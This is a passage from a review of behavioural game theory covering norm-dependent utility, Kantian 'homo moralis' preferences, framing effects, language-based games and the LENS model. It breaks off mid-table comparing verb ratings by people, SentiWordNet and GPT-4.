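The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri builds this kind of conditionality into her definition of a social norm, which *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms* (Bicchieri and Sontuoso, 2020) explains. A person must know that a rule applies to her situation. She must also prefer to follow it if she believes that enough others will follow it and that enough others think she ought to. If either belief is missing, she may ignore the rule without having changed her values. A social norm exists in a group when the group's members have such preferences, and they follow the norm when they also hold both beliefs and the beliefs are correct.

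In Bicchieri's utility function, a player loses φ times the largest loss that a violation causes to anyone other than the violator. Suppose the norm in the running dilemma requires cooperation with a cooperator and requires nothing against a defector. Exploiting a cooperator lowers the victim's payoff from 3 to 0, so the exploiter's utility is 5 − 3φ. Cooperation is a best response to cooperation if φ ≥ 2/3. The victim also loses 3φ from the violation, which leaves her with −3φ, so she would rather defect against a defector. The dilemma becomes a coordination game, as it does with inequity aversion, but here the players lose utility because someone has broken a rule.

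López-Pérez (2008), in *Aversion to norm-breaking*, gives a simpler account in which some people are selfish and others have internalised a norm of efficiency and equality. Those who have internalised the norm feel shame when they break it, which lowers their utility by φ times the number of players who have respected it. A violator therefore feels less shame when fewer others have complied. In the running dilemma, exploiting a cooperator gives a principled player 5 − φ, while defecting against a defector still gives 1. She cooperates with a cooperator if φ ≥ 2. With φ = 3, her utilities match those of the guilty players described earlier.

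The utility a player loses by breaking a norm does not depend on the size of the violation, so a dictator who should give 5 dollars feels as bad about giving 4.90 as about giving nothing. López-Pérez calls this an extreme simplification. His full model adds anger, which makes people who kept the norm willing to pay to punish those who broke it. Unlike Rabin's model of reciprocity, it does not require beliefs about beliefs, because players react to what others did and ignore why they did it.

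Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for rules that people follow conditionally, and treats moral rules as unconditional. Ross, Stirling and Tummolini (2024), in *Modeling Norm-Governed Communities with Conditional Games*, doubt that behaviour divides so clearly. They suspect that very few people would keep following a rule that left them worse off if they expected no one else to follow it.

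### One's own standard and other people's

All the models so far give everyone the same norm. Capraro and Perc replace the shared rating with Pᵢ(a), player i's own view of how right the action is:

Uᵢ(a) = vᵢ(πᵢ(a)) + ψᵢPᵢ(a),

where vᵢ is the value of money to her and ψᵢ is her weight on her personal norm. Two people can now behave differently because they disagree about what is right, even if both care equally about doing it.

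Researchers measure Pᵢ(a) by asking people directly. They can pay for correct answers when they ask about other people's ratings, but not when they ask for a person's own, because only the person herself knows what she thinks. Someone who intends to keep the money may also say that keeping it is fine.

Zvonimir Bašić and Eugenio Verrina include both kinds of norm. If S(a) is the social rating of an action, their function has the form

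Uᵢ(a) = vᵢ(πᵢ(a)) + φᵢS(a) + ψᵢPᵢ(a).

Suppose a player in the running dilemma knows that others rate cooperating with a cooperator at +1 and exploiting him at −1, but she personally sees nothing wrong with either. Her personal norm gives her no reason to cooperate, so she cooperates with him only if φ is at least 1. If she shared the others' view, the sum of φ and ψ would have to be at least 1. Bašić and Verrina found that social and personal norms each helped to predict behaviour after controlling for the other.

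Capraro and Perc argue that personal norms matter more than social norms in anonymous one-shot games. They cite an experiment by Schram and Charness in which other people advised dictators on what they ought to do. The advice increased giving only when the dictators' choices were public. Dimant, van Kleef and Shalvi found that promoting either an injunctive or a descriptive norm had no effect on honesty. Asking people what they personally thought was right, however, increased giving in a dictator game, and the effect carried over to a prisoner's dilemma they played next. The same question increased online donations to charities by 44%.

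These studies show that personal norms can affect behaviour in private, but asking people about morality just before they choose may also tell them what the researcher hopes to see and remind them of social norms. Capraro and Perc also report that drawing attention to injunctive norms affected choices in an anonymous prisoner's dilemma, so these norms can influence private behaviour too.

A better test sets two norms against each other. Capraro and Perc describe three such comparisons. In the trade-off game, a player chooses between an equal division and one with a larger total.

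| Norms compared | Game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Descriptive and injunctive** | Dictator game | People tended to follow the descriptive norm |
| **Descriptive and personal** | Trade-off game | People tended to follow the personal norm |
| **Injunctive and personal** | Trade-off game | Some followed one and some the other |

The last comparison found that personal and injunctive norms had similar effects, and the norm with the stronger effect in one game may have the weaker effect in another, so these studies don't justify ranking personal norms first and injunctive norms last. With only one study for each comparison, the evidence favours a model with both kinds of norm over a model with personal norms alone. Social norms may also matter more when other people are watching, but Capraro and Perc knew of no study that had compared different kinds of norm in public decisions.

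### Inventing a norm for every result

A model that lets N(a) take any value can explain every choice, so it predicts none. For example, if dictators give half, a theorist can say that the norm is equality, and if they keep everything, that the norm is different in this game. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2021), in *A Theory of Injunctive Norms*, acknowledge this as a serious concern about their own approach.

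Measuring the norm separately is one answer. Krupka and Weber's raters did not play the games, and the dictators in their new experiment did not know about the ratings. The ratings could have been the same in both games or changed in the wrong direction. The raters may have reported what they expected dictators to do, but then nearly all of them must have expected equal splits, which were far from universal. Krupka and Weber also needed the money term to predict behaviour, so the ratings were not just forecasts of behaviour.

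The method has passed several checks. In one, reported in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015) collected ratings from dictators, recipients and uninvolved people and found that the rater's role made no difference. If people had bent their ratings to suit their own interests, dictators should have been more lenient.

Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *When in Rome*, applied the method to tipping and punctuality, for which norms are known to vary between countries. They asked students to match the ratings of someone from the same university or someone born in a particular country. According to Krupka and Weber's account of an earlier version of this study, foreign-born students gave different ratings when matching American students than when matching people from their home country, in line with the known differences. The method therefore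 seems to measure what a particular group thinks, so researchers have to choose the right group.

*On Injunctive Norms* (Juan-Bartroli, 2025) used the method in seven types of game, with two versions of each. As in earlier work, adding an option to take money changed the ratings in a dictator game. In a public-goods game, participants rated higher contributions as more appropriate even when contributing reduced the group's total payoff, which a theory based on money would not have suggested.

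These checks make it unlikely that the ratings are arbitrary, but they do not explain where the norms come from. A researcher studying a new game must collect new ratings before predicting how people will play it.

### Deriving the norm from the payoffs

The other answer is a theory that calculates the norm in advance. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov start from the idea that people are dissatisfied with an outcome if they could have done better. To find player i's dissatisfaction with outcome x, take every outcome that would have given her more and add up the differences:

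Dᵢ(x) = Σ_c max(uᵢ(c) − uᵢ(x), 0).

The dissatisfaction of all the players is then added up for each outcome. The outcome with the lowest total is the most appropriate and is rated +1, the one with the highest total is rated −1, and the others are rated proportionally in between. Each player's dissatisfaction depends only on their own payoffs, but the norm depends on everyone's dissatisfaction.

In the running dilemma, a player can earn 5, 3, 1 or 0. If utility equals money, her dissatisfaction is 0 when she earns 5, and 5 − 3 = 2 when she earns 3. When she earns 1, it is 4 + 2 = 6, and when she earns 0, it is 5 + 3 + 1 = 9.

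| Outcome | Payoffs | Total dissatisfaction | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3, 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 |
| **One cooperates** | 5, 0 or 0, 5 | 0 + 9 = 9 | −0.25 |
| **Both defect** | 1, 1 | 6 + 6 = 12 | −1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating gives 3 + φ and defecting gives 5 − 0.25φ, so cooperation is a best response if φ ≥ 1.6. Against a defector, cooperating gives −0.25φ and defecting gives 1 − φ, so cooperation is a best response if φ ≥ 4/3. People who care enough about the norm therefore cooperate even with defectors. The theory predicts the right norm for two cooperators but does not explain conditional cooperation when players move simultaneously. When players move in turn, the theory adds a second norm of punishing anyone who has made the best outcome impossible, which can justify defecting in reply to defection.

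The theory does explain why options that seem irrelevant matter. When two players divide a fixed sum and the options are evenly spaced, it predicts that the middle option is the most appropriate. If dictators can give up to 5 dollars, the middle option is giving 2.50 dollars. If they can also take up to 5 dollars, the middle option is giving nothing. If they can take only 1 dollar, it is giving 2 dollars, but List found no clear peak there, and Krupka and Weber's raters still thought an equal split of the dictator's 5 dollars most appropriate. The theory correctly predicts the direction of the change, but not always the norm itself.

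With only two options, the one with the larger total is always the norm. If a dictator must choose between keeping all 10 dollars and giving away 5, the totals are equal, so the theory rates both actions +1 and implies that she has no moral reason to share, which is hard to believe. The prediction changes if each additional dollar is worth less than the last, because the recipient then loses more utility from getting nothing than the dictator loses from sharing.

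That assumption is sensible, but it again gives the theorist a choice. In some of Engelmann and Strobel's three-person games, one division has the largest total and another is best for the poorest person. The norm is to choose the first if utility is linear and the second if it is logarithmic. In two of these games, about 40% of people chose each of these divisions. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov regard the two calculations as different ways of thinking about what is appropriate. They may be right, but a theory that allows both does not predict which one a given person will use.

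Other failures are harder to fix. In the theory, a change that leaves somebody worse off and nobody better off is never an improvement. Capraro and Perc point out that some people refuse to tell lies that would benefit both players, and that people sometimes choose an option that is worse for everyone when the instructions describe the better one as wrong. Payoffs alone cannot explain either result.

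Ross and colleagues raise the related problem that some norms leave people worse off but survive because everyone is afraid to admit disliking them. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, whose models exclude such cases, reply that their theory describes what people judge to be right, which can differ from a society's established customs, and that it helps explain why people criticise harmful customs.

Juan-Bartroli instead derives the norm by rating each action according to what a player would earn if everyone chose it. In the running dilemma, each player earns 3 if everyone cooperates and 1 if everyone defects, so the ratings are +1 and −1, as assumed at the beginning of this section. The ratings he collected supported the prediction that a dominant action can be inappropriate when everyone would be worse off if all players chose it. But the theory wrongly predicted that wasteful contributions to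 a public good would be inappropriate, and that a dictator who had done more of the work could appropriately keep more than half. Juan-Bartroli accounts for most of these failures by adding social preferences to the calculation, which makes the theory more complicated.

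## Kantian preferences: choosing what would be best if everyone chose it

Juan-Bartroli's idea of rating an action by what a player would earn if everyone chose it comes from an earlier model of preferences. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe a player who cares partly about her actual payoff and partly about this hypothetical one. If she chooses x and the other player chooses y, her utility is

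U(x, y) = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x),

where π(x, y) is what x earns against y. The weight κ, between 0 and 1, is her degree of morality. At κ = 0 she is selfish. At κ = 1 she ignores what the other player does and picks the action that would pay best if both chose it. Alger and Weibull call anyone with this utility function *homo moralis*.

They link the second term to Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on a maxim, or rule of conduct, that one could also want as a universal law. The player gives some weight to what would happen if the other player made the same choice, though she does not believe that her choice will make him do so. The model is narrower than Kant's ethics because the player judges a universal rule only by the payoff it would produce.

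### Cooperating with defectors

These are the row player's utilities in the running prisoner's dilemma:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 3κ |
| **Defect** | 5 − 4κ | 1 |

Cooperation is a best response to defection if κ ≥ 1/3 and to cooperation if κ ≥ 1/2. Cooperation is therefore dominant if κ ≥ 1/2, and defection is dominant if κ < 1/3.

A player whose κ lies between the two thresholds cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators, as in the norm model that rated cooperation +1 and defection −1. Universal cooperation pays 2 dollars more than universal defection, so with κ = 0.4, cooperating has a moral value of 0.8 to her whatever the other player does. The cost of cooperating, weighted by 1 − κ, is 0.6 against a defector and 1.2 against a cooperator. She therefore cooperates only if she thinks the other player is at most one-third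 likely to cooperate.

Inequity aversion has the opposite effect, since a high enough β produces a coordination game in which cooperation requires trust. Two players with a κ between 1/3 and 1/2 face a game like chicken, in which one cooperates and the other defects in each pure-strategy equilibrium. When κ is above 1/2, trust is irrelevant. The Kantian model can therefore explain why some people cooperate even when they expect to be exploited, but not why real players are more willing to cooperate when they expect others to do so.

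Juan-Bartroli shows that *homo moralis* can be rewritten as a player who follows a norm, which explains the resemblance to the norm model. In this game, the weight on the norm is φ = κ/(1 − κ).

### When the players have different roles

A dictator and a recipient can't do the same thing, so Alger and Weibull suppose that chance assigns the roles with equal probability and that a strategy specifies what the player would do in each role. The player then asks what she would earn on average if both players used her strategy.

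A dictator who values x dollars at v(x) chooses the share s of 1 dollar to give away that maximises v(1 − s) + κv(s). If each extra dollar is worth the same to her, she gives nothing at any κ below 1, since a rule of sharing leaves average earnings unchanged. If each extra dollar is worth less the more she has, a rule of sharing protects her against being the one with nothing. When v is the logarithm, she gives κ/(1 + κ), which is a sixth at κ = 0.2 and half at κ = 1. An altruist who values the recipient's well-being at κ times her own would give the same amount, so dictator games can't distinguish the two motives.

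Roles also allow conditional cooperation. Suppose the players in the running dilemma move in turn, and consider the strategy of cooperating as first mover and copying the other player as second mover. If both players use it, neither defects first, so replying to defection with defection carries no moral penalty. Exploiting a first mover who cooperated does carry a penalty, because if both players did this, each would get 5 in one role and 0 in the other, an average of 2.5 instead of 3. This loss is small compared with the 2 dollars gained by exploiting a cooperator, so two players with this strategy are in equilibrium only if κ is at least 2/3.

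### The evolutionary argument

Alger and Weibull derived this utility function by asking which preferences would survive if people with higher payoffs left more descendants or imitators. The answer depends on assortative matching, the tendency of people to meet others of their own type more often than chance would produce. Its degree, σ, is the probability that someone of a given type meets another person of that type, in the limit as the type becomes vanishingly rare.

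With random matching in a large population, σ is zero. It is one half between siblings who each inherit their values from one randomly chosen parent. It can also be positive among unrelated people, because new values often spread within a group whose members deal mainly with each other. In Alger and Weibull's example, a teacher changes the business ethics of 40 students in a class of 100, and each graduate has a 50% chance of choosing a business partner from the class, so σ is about 0.2.

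Their main result is that *homo moralis* with κ = σ is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a small group of newcomers who behave differently earns less than the residents. To see why, suppose all residents play y and a few mutants play x. A mutant meets another mutant with probability σ and a resident otherwise, so mutants earn on average

(1 − σ)π(x, y) + σπ(x, x).

This is the utility of *homo moralis* with κ = σ. If the residents choose the action that maximises it, no mutant can do better, but if they all play another action, some mutant can.

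The proof assumes that people interact in pairs, cannot see each other's preferences or choose their partners, and play an equilibrium given correct beliefs about the population. The stability result also requires the residents to have a unique best response. Selfishness survives when σ is zero, or when selfish and moral people would behave the same way.

The theory also predicts that a person's degree of morality, κ, will vary by setting, and may be high within the family and low in an anonymous market. Taken strictly, the theory implies that randomly paired strangers in a laboratory will be selfish, unless they bring habits from elsewhere.

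*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to the stability result and a way to repair it. But the repaired result fails if the population can settle on equilibria in which players randomise or take different actions from one another. When randomising is allowed, any stable preference produces the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. The evolutionary argument is therefore better evidence that assortative matching favours some departure from selfishness than that this departure must be Kantian.

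### Estimating κ

Separating Kantian concern from altruism and inequity aversion requires choices that depend on what a player would have done in the other role. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, had 136 participants at Tilburg University play 18 games: six sequential prisoner's dilemmas, six trust games and six small ultimatum games. Participants knew they were equally likely to have either role, chose what to do in each, and stated what they expected others to do.

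In one trust game, the first mover can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second mover, who then either shares, giving both players 50, or keeps 90 and leaves 10. Another version raises the payoff from sharing to 70 each. A first mover who is certain that the second mover will keep the 90 expects 10 from trusting in both versions, so the change makes no difference to her if she cares only about actual payoffs. If she has a Kantian concern and would share as second mover herself, the change makes trusting more attractive, because everyone would now get 70 if everyone trusted and shared. With an α of zero, she needs a κ of 1/3 to trust in the first version but only 1/5 in the second.

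Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated κ together with α and β by adding the two Fehr-Schmidt penalties to the *homo moralis* function. They excluded 24 participants with implausibly large estimates. These are the results for the other 112, first treated as one type of person and then divided into two:

| | Share | α | β | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One type** | 100% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| **Two types: first** | 62% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
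| **Two types: second** | 38% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

With three types, κ was between 0.09 and 0.15. It was about 0.2 under the assumption that the value of money is logarithmic. Types differed much more in their dislike of being ahead than in their Kantian concern.

A κ of 0.10 is far too low to produce cooperation in the running dilemma by itself, but it can do so when combined with inequity aversion. For a player with both motives, cooperating is a best response to cooperation if β ≥ 0.4 − 0.8κ. The first type's β of 0.35 is below the 0.4 required when κ is zero but above the 0.32 required when κ is 0.10. She still defects against defectors, and in a simultaneous game she cooperates only if she is at least about 90% sure that her partner will.

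Adding κ made the model fit the choices noticeably better, even after a penalty for the extra parameter. Its value for prediction is less clear. Van Leeuwen and Alger left out one game at a time and predicted each person's strategy in it from the other 17:

| Motives in the model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| **Self-interest** | 48.8% |
| **α and β** | 55.2% |
| **α, β and κ** | 55.5% |
| **α, β and reciprocity** | 59.1% |
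| **All of these** | 58.8% |

In these individual estimates, which assume risk neutrality, κ contributes almost nothing. It contributes more in estimates that allow for risk aversion and sort people into one or two types. Asking participants to decide for both roles may also have encouraged Kantian reasoning. In another experiment, Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that people behave more generously when the uncertainty about roles is more salient.

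### Rejecting ultimatum offers

Kantian preferences alone give a responder no reason to reject money. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) prove in *Social preferences or moral concerns* that, leaving aside the extreme case of κ = 1, a player whose preferences combine κ and α rejects some positive offers only if α is above zero. They call a positive α spite, though it is the same parameter as the dislike of being behind in the Fehr-Schmidt model.

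Morality still matters in their model because it amplifies this dislike. If the value of money is linear and the player would herself offer at least as much as she demands, the smallest share she accepts is

α/(1 − κ + 2α).

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 25% at κ = 0 and about 29% at κ = 0.25. A more Kantian responder puts less weight on her own money, so the payoff gap matters relatively more. This may explain why people who score higher on measures of morality or rule-following tend to demand more. However, the effect depends on how the function is written. If 1 − κ also multiplied α, the threshold would not depend on κ.

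The model also predicts that a sufficiently Kantian player never demands more than she would offer, because if both players did demand more than they would offer, both would get nothing. This fits a finding by Çelen and colleagues that responders are more likely to reject offers lower than those they would have made.

The same logic gives a possible reason, other than reciprocity, why responders rejected an 8–2 offer more often when the proposer could have offered 5–5. A responder who would have offered 5–5 herself can reject 8–2 without lowering the payoff everyone would get from using her strategy, because nobody would then offer 8–2. When 8–2 is the only possible offer, a rule of rejecting it would cost everyone 5 on average. With κ = 0.1, she rejects if α is above 0.3 in the first case and above 0.47 in the second.

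Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe then used the choices of 96 of the Tilburg participants to predict how three types of people would play other games. Two types would reject some positive offers. Of these two, one would give away nearly 40% of the money as dictator and the other would give nothing. Similarly, Brañas-Garza and colleagues had found that dictators who gave nothing or half were the most likely to demand high offers. But the average participant is predicted to accept anything above about 3% of the money, compared with 33% in the earlier experiment. The evidence that the generous type rejects out of spite is weak, because its estimated α of 0.13 has a standard error of 0.08. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe treat the exercise as qualitative.

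### What counts as the same action

Alger and Weibull stress that *homo moralis* differs from anyone who cares only about the final division of money, because she also considers what would happen if everyone chose as she does, which may never occur. Capraro and colleagues define outcome-based preferences more broadly, to include any utility function that depends only on who is playing and how much money each combination of actions pays. *Homo moralis* meets this definition whenever π is money. She therefore chooses the same way whatever the actions are called, and tells any lie that would earn both players more, although many people refuse to. The model also cannot explain why some dictators stop giving money when they are allowed to take it, since the new option does not change how she ranks the old ones.

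The payoff π could include things other than money, but a researcher would then have to specify them in advance.

Another difficulty is that a Kantian player's choice depends on how one defines an action. Suppose two players each choose A or B. If they choose the same action, both earn nothing. If they choose differently, the one who chose A earns 2 and the other earns 1. A player with κ = 1 tosses a coin to choose, and two such players earn 0.75 each on average. If chance labels one of them "first" and the other "second", they can both adopt the rule "A if first, B if second", which doubles their average earnings to 1.50 each even though the actions and payoffs are unchanged.

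The thresholds in the running dilemma are sensitive in the same way. They apply when a player can only choose between cooperating and defecting. If she can instead choose any probability of cooperating, and asks what would happen if everyone chose the same probability, the thresholds of 1/3 and 1/2 become 1/4 and 2/3. A player with κ = 0.6 would always cooperate if she had only the two actions, but if two such players could choose probabilities, each would cooperate with a probability of 87.5% in equilibrium. If everyone defects occasionally, most defectors meet cooperators, and this lowers average earnings much less than mutual defection does. Kant's principle has a similar problem, since the same act can fall under many maxims.

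John Roemer's Kantian equilibrium also leads players to think beyond their own best response. It is an outcome in which no player would prefer everyone to change their behaviour in the same way. Roemer changes the definition of equilibrium but not the players' preferences, whereas *homo moralis* has unusual preferences and plays an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In the dilemma used as the running example, mutual cooperation is a Kantian equilibrium even if both players care only about their own money.

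In team reasoning, a player asks "What should we do?" and then does her part. The best plan for a team may give its members different actions, while *homo moralis* imagines everyone following a single strategy. Team reasoning predicts cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but Capraro and colleagues point out that most versions assume the team aims to maximize the total payoff. Those versions therefore cannot explain giving in dictator games, where the total is fixed, or rejections in ultimatum games, which reduce the total to zero.

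## How the wording of a game changes choices

Anyone with outcome-based preferences, *homo moralis* included, plays two games identically if the players and payoffs are the same. Real players often don't, because the wording also affects their choices. Psychologists call this a framing effect.

*Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known case. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross called a prisoner's dilemma the "Wall Street Game" for some players and the "Community Game" for others. Those who played the "Community Game" cooperated more. The players were American college students in one experiment and Israeli pilots and their instructors in another. The name affected choices from the first round, and by much more than people had predicted. The people making the predictions relied on the players'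 reputations, and failed to distinguish cooperators from defectors.

*Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* cites a similar effect from a 1974 experiment, in which players cooperated more in "international negotiations" than in "economic bargaining". But the effect can reverse. In *Social framing effects in leadership by example*, Cartwright and Drouvelis (2024) used the Wall Street and Community names in a game where one player contributes before the others. Contributions were lowest under the Community name with the neutral title "first mover", mainly because leaders gave less and followers then gave less too.

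### Renaming the actions

In 2017 Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues varied the wording of the responder's options in an ultimatum game. For some responders, turning down an offer was called "reject the proposer's offer", and for others it was called "reduce the proposer's payoff". The money was the same, but responders turned down low offers more often when the option was called rejection. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, the name makes no difference to the smallest offer a responder accepts.

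In Valerio Capraro and David Rand's trade-off game (2018), one of three players chooses between an equal division and an unequal one with a larger total. Suppose the options are 10 dollars each, or 10 for her, 10 for the second player and 16 for the third. An inequity-averse chooser takes the first, and one who wants the largest total takes the second. Capraro and Rand found that the choice also depends on the labels. People favoured the equal division when the options were labelled "more fair" and "less fair", and the larger total when they were labelled "more generous" and "less generous". Both pairs of labels are accurate, but they draw attention to different virtues. The chooser in this example gets 10 dollars either way, so even a slight preference for one word could decide her choice.

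Words can also affect expensive choices. In an experiment by Capraro and Andrea Vanzo, dictators could only keep everything or give everything away. A Fehr-Schmidt dictator always keeps everything, since giving it away would leave her with nothing and far behind the recipient. Six versions of the game used different verbs for the same actions. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, report that 5% of dictators gave everything when the generous option was to "boost" the recipient, and 29% did so when the selfish option was to "steal".

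The evidence is weaker for the best-known change of frame, from giving to taking, which also changes who starts with the money. Krupka and Weber found more equal splits when dictators could take as well as give, but the review by Capraro and colleagues lists four studies that found no such increase: Eckel and Grossman (1996), Dreber and colleagues (2013), Halvorsen (2015) and Hauge and colleagues (2016). Small samples may explain some of these null results, since an experiment needs about 230 dictators per group for an 80% chance of detecting the small difference that Flage estimated.

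When Capraro, Vanzo and Antonio Cabrales let recipients choose which instructions the dictator would read, a significant share chose wording likely to earn them more. In another experiment, people who scored high on honesty and humility were more willing to accept a bribe when the experimenters called it a "cooperation act".

### Beliefs, norms or the words themselves

The name of a game may change what players expect of each other. The guilty players described earlier cooperate if they think the other player is more than 50% likely to do so. If the word "community" raises that estimate from 40% to 60%, they switch from defection to cooperation, even though their preferences depend only on payoffs and have not changed.

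In 2012, Tore Ellingsen and colleagues tested why a game's name affects cooperation by calling the same game either the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game". Players cooperated more under the first name when both chose simultaneously. The difference disappeared when only one player had a choice or when the players moved in turn. If the name had made people want to cooperate, it should have worked in those conditions too. They concluded that such names help players coordinate by changing their beliefs.

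*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), an earlier version of Cartwright and Drouvelis's work, also suggests that a game's name affects choices through beliefs. The name's effect disappeared after they controlled for what players expected others to do and what players thought others expected. This is weaker evidence than Ellingsen's, because people who already intend to contribute may assume that others will too. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reports mixed framing effects in public-goods games, where both beliefs and separately measured social preferences predicted contributions.

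A change in the norm can explain the dictator and trade-off results, whereas beliefs about the other player's move cannot, because nobody else moves. Suppose a dictator must either keep all of her 10 dollars or give it all away. With the norm-dependent utility described earlier, she gives if φ times the difference between the two actions' ratings is at least 10. If calling the selfish action "stealing" widens that difference from 1 to 1.6, the φ she needs falls from 10 to 6.25. Capraro and Vanzo found that the verbs changed people's moral judgements, and Capraro and Rand found the same for the labels in their game. Daphne Chang, Roy Chen and Erin Krupka attributed framing effects to changes in the injunctive norm.

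The ultimatum results also fit this explanation if people think reducing someone's payoff is worse than rejecting an offer. The title of Eriksson's paper states that costly punishment evokes moral concern "in particular when framed as payoff reduction". *Human behaviour through a LENS* (Capraro, 2025) reports the opposite, that people rated payoff reduction as more acceptable. This summary is probably mistaken, because it would make it hard to explain why responders chose payoff reduction less often.

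A third possibility is that people attach value to the descriptions themselves. Capraro and colleagues point out that drivers react when petrol goes from 3.99 to 4.00 dollars but not from 3.98 to 3.99. No moral norm distinguishes these prices, and the drivers' choice doesn't depend on what anyone else does. The table shows where each explanation predicts an effect of wording.

| What the wording changes | Dilemma, both players choose | Dilemma, one player chooses | Dictator and trade-off games | Petrol prices |
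|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs about the other player** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **The norm** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **The value of the description itself** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Observed** | Usually | No, in one study | Yes | Yes |

No single explanation fits every column. Most plausibly, the name of a game mainly affects what people expect others to do, while the name of an action affects how they judge it. Showing that wording affects choices in these games in some further way is harder, because it would require two descriptions that lead to different choices even though people hold the same beliefs and give the actions the same moral ratings under both.

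### Utility defined over descriptions

Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Language-based Games*, offer a formal theory that can accommodate all three explanations. It starts with an underlying language, which is a set of sentences about the game, such as "Alice defects" and "Bob believes that Alice will defect". A situation is a complete and consistent description in that language, and each player's utility function assigns a number to every situation. A player can prefer one state of the world to another only if the language can express the difference.

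If utilities are assigned to sentences that mention only actions, the result is an ordinary game. Adding sentences about probabilistic beliefs gives the psychological games used to model reciprocity. If "Alice steals 10 dollars" and "Alice keeps 10 dollars" are separate sentences, they can have different utilities even though the money is the same.

Their example uses the running prisoner's dilemma, with players who hate to live up to low expectations. In the version that Capraro and colleagues give, Alice loses 6 if she defects and Bob was certain that she would. Her utilities are:

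| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Alice defects, and Bob was not certain of it** | 5 | 1 |
| **Alice defects, and Bob was certain of it** | −1 | −5 |

Bob's utilities follow the same rule. If Bob is certain that Alice will defect, she does better by cooperating, whatever he does. If he has any doubt, she does better by defecting.

This game has no Nash equilibrium, even if players can randomise. In an equilibrium, each player knows the probabilities with which the other acts. If Alice cooperates with any positive probability, Bob can't be certain that she will defect, so the penalty never applies and she should always defect. But if she always defects, Bob is certain of it, the penalty applies, and she should cooperate. She therefore has a reason to change any strategy she chooses. The same argument works for any penalty above 1.

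Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in ordinary finite games because expected utility changes smoothly with the probabilities. In this game, Alice's utility jumps. If Bob defects and thinks she is 99.9% likely to defect, defecting gives her 1, but if he is 100% sure, it gives her −5. The jump occurs because the game is described in a coarse language that can only express whether Bob is certain of what Alice will do. Suppose instead that the penalty for defecting is 6 times the probability Bob assigns to it. If each player cooperates with probability p, defecting gains Alice 1 + p in money and carries a penalty of 6(1 − p). These are equal at p = 5/7, so there is an equilibrium in which each player cooperates about 71% of the time.

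Bjorndahl and colleagues suggest a weaker requirement than equilibrium, called rationalizability. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief that is consistent with everyone being rational, everyone believing that everyone is rational, and so on. They prove that a rationalizable action always exists when utilities depend on finitely many sentences. In this game, though, both actions are rationalizable, so the theory does not predict which one Alice will choose. She may defect because she thinks Bob expects cooperation, or cooperate because she thinks he is sure she will defect.

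Capraro and colleagues also use coarse languages to explain puzzles outside social games, such as the Allais paradox. Most people prefer 1 million dollars for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of 5 million to an 11% chance of 1 million. An expected-utility maximiser with the first preference would prefer the 11% chance of 1 million.

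Suppose people translate probabilities into words. They call both 10% and 11% "unlikely" and treat them as 10%. They treat "likely" as 90%, and they call the 1% risk of nothing a "slight chance" and treat it as 2.5%. Let the utilities be −10 for nothing, 1 for 1 million and 3 for 5 million. A gamble with a likely 1 million, an unlikely 5 million and a slight chance of nothing is then worth 0.9 + 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.95, less than the 1 from a certain million.

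However, this prediction depends on arbitrary choices, such as the zero point of the utility scale. Adding 10 to all three utilities should not affect the preference, but it makes the gamble worth 11.2 and the certain million 11, which reverses it. The reversal occurs because the translated probabilities add up to 102.5%. The example still shows that a coarse language can produce the paradox.

### From words to emotions and norms

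Language-based games do not specify which number belongs to which description. Capraro's LENS model is meant to explain where the numbers come from. Linguistic content triggers Emotions and suggests Norms, which interact to determine the player's Strategy. The word "steal", for example, may make a dictator feel guilty and think that others would condemn the act.

Evidence supports most of the links. Besides the studies in which labels changed moral judgements, Capraro cites an experiment in which people lied more after recalling something that made them angry and less after recalling something that made them feel guilty. Encouraging people to rely on their emotions has also increased cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. The link from norms to choices is less reliable. Appeals to norms sometimes fail, as in the honesty experiment described earlier, and in one study, reminding people of their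 personal norms made them more self-serving when they could overpay themselves for a task.

Capraro knows of little work on how emotions and norms interact, a serious gap because their interaction is central to the LENS model. The model is also qualitative, with no utility function, so it doesn't predict how much a new word will change behaviour or what happens when an emotion and a norm conflict. It includes beliefs about other people's behaviour only as descriptive norms, and Capraro writes that there is little research on whether wording changes them. Yet the experiments on game names are mostly about such beliefs, and Liberman and colleagues found that the name changed how likely players thought the other player was to cooperate.

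### Scoring the instructions

To predict behaviour, a researcher needs a number for each description before seeing what people choose. Sentiment analysis, which measures how positive or negative a text is, can supply one. Older tools score words but mostly ignore context. Capraro compared scores from one of them, SentiWordNet, with 567 Americans' ratings of the six verbs in the dictator experiment. The last column shows how much more positive the generous action was than the selfish one, based on scores from 1 to 7 by OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

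| Verb | People's rating | SentiWordNet | GPT-4: generous minus selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Boost** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
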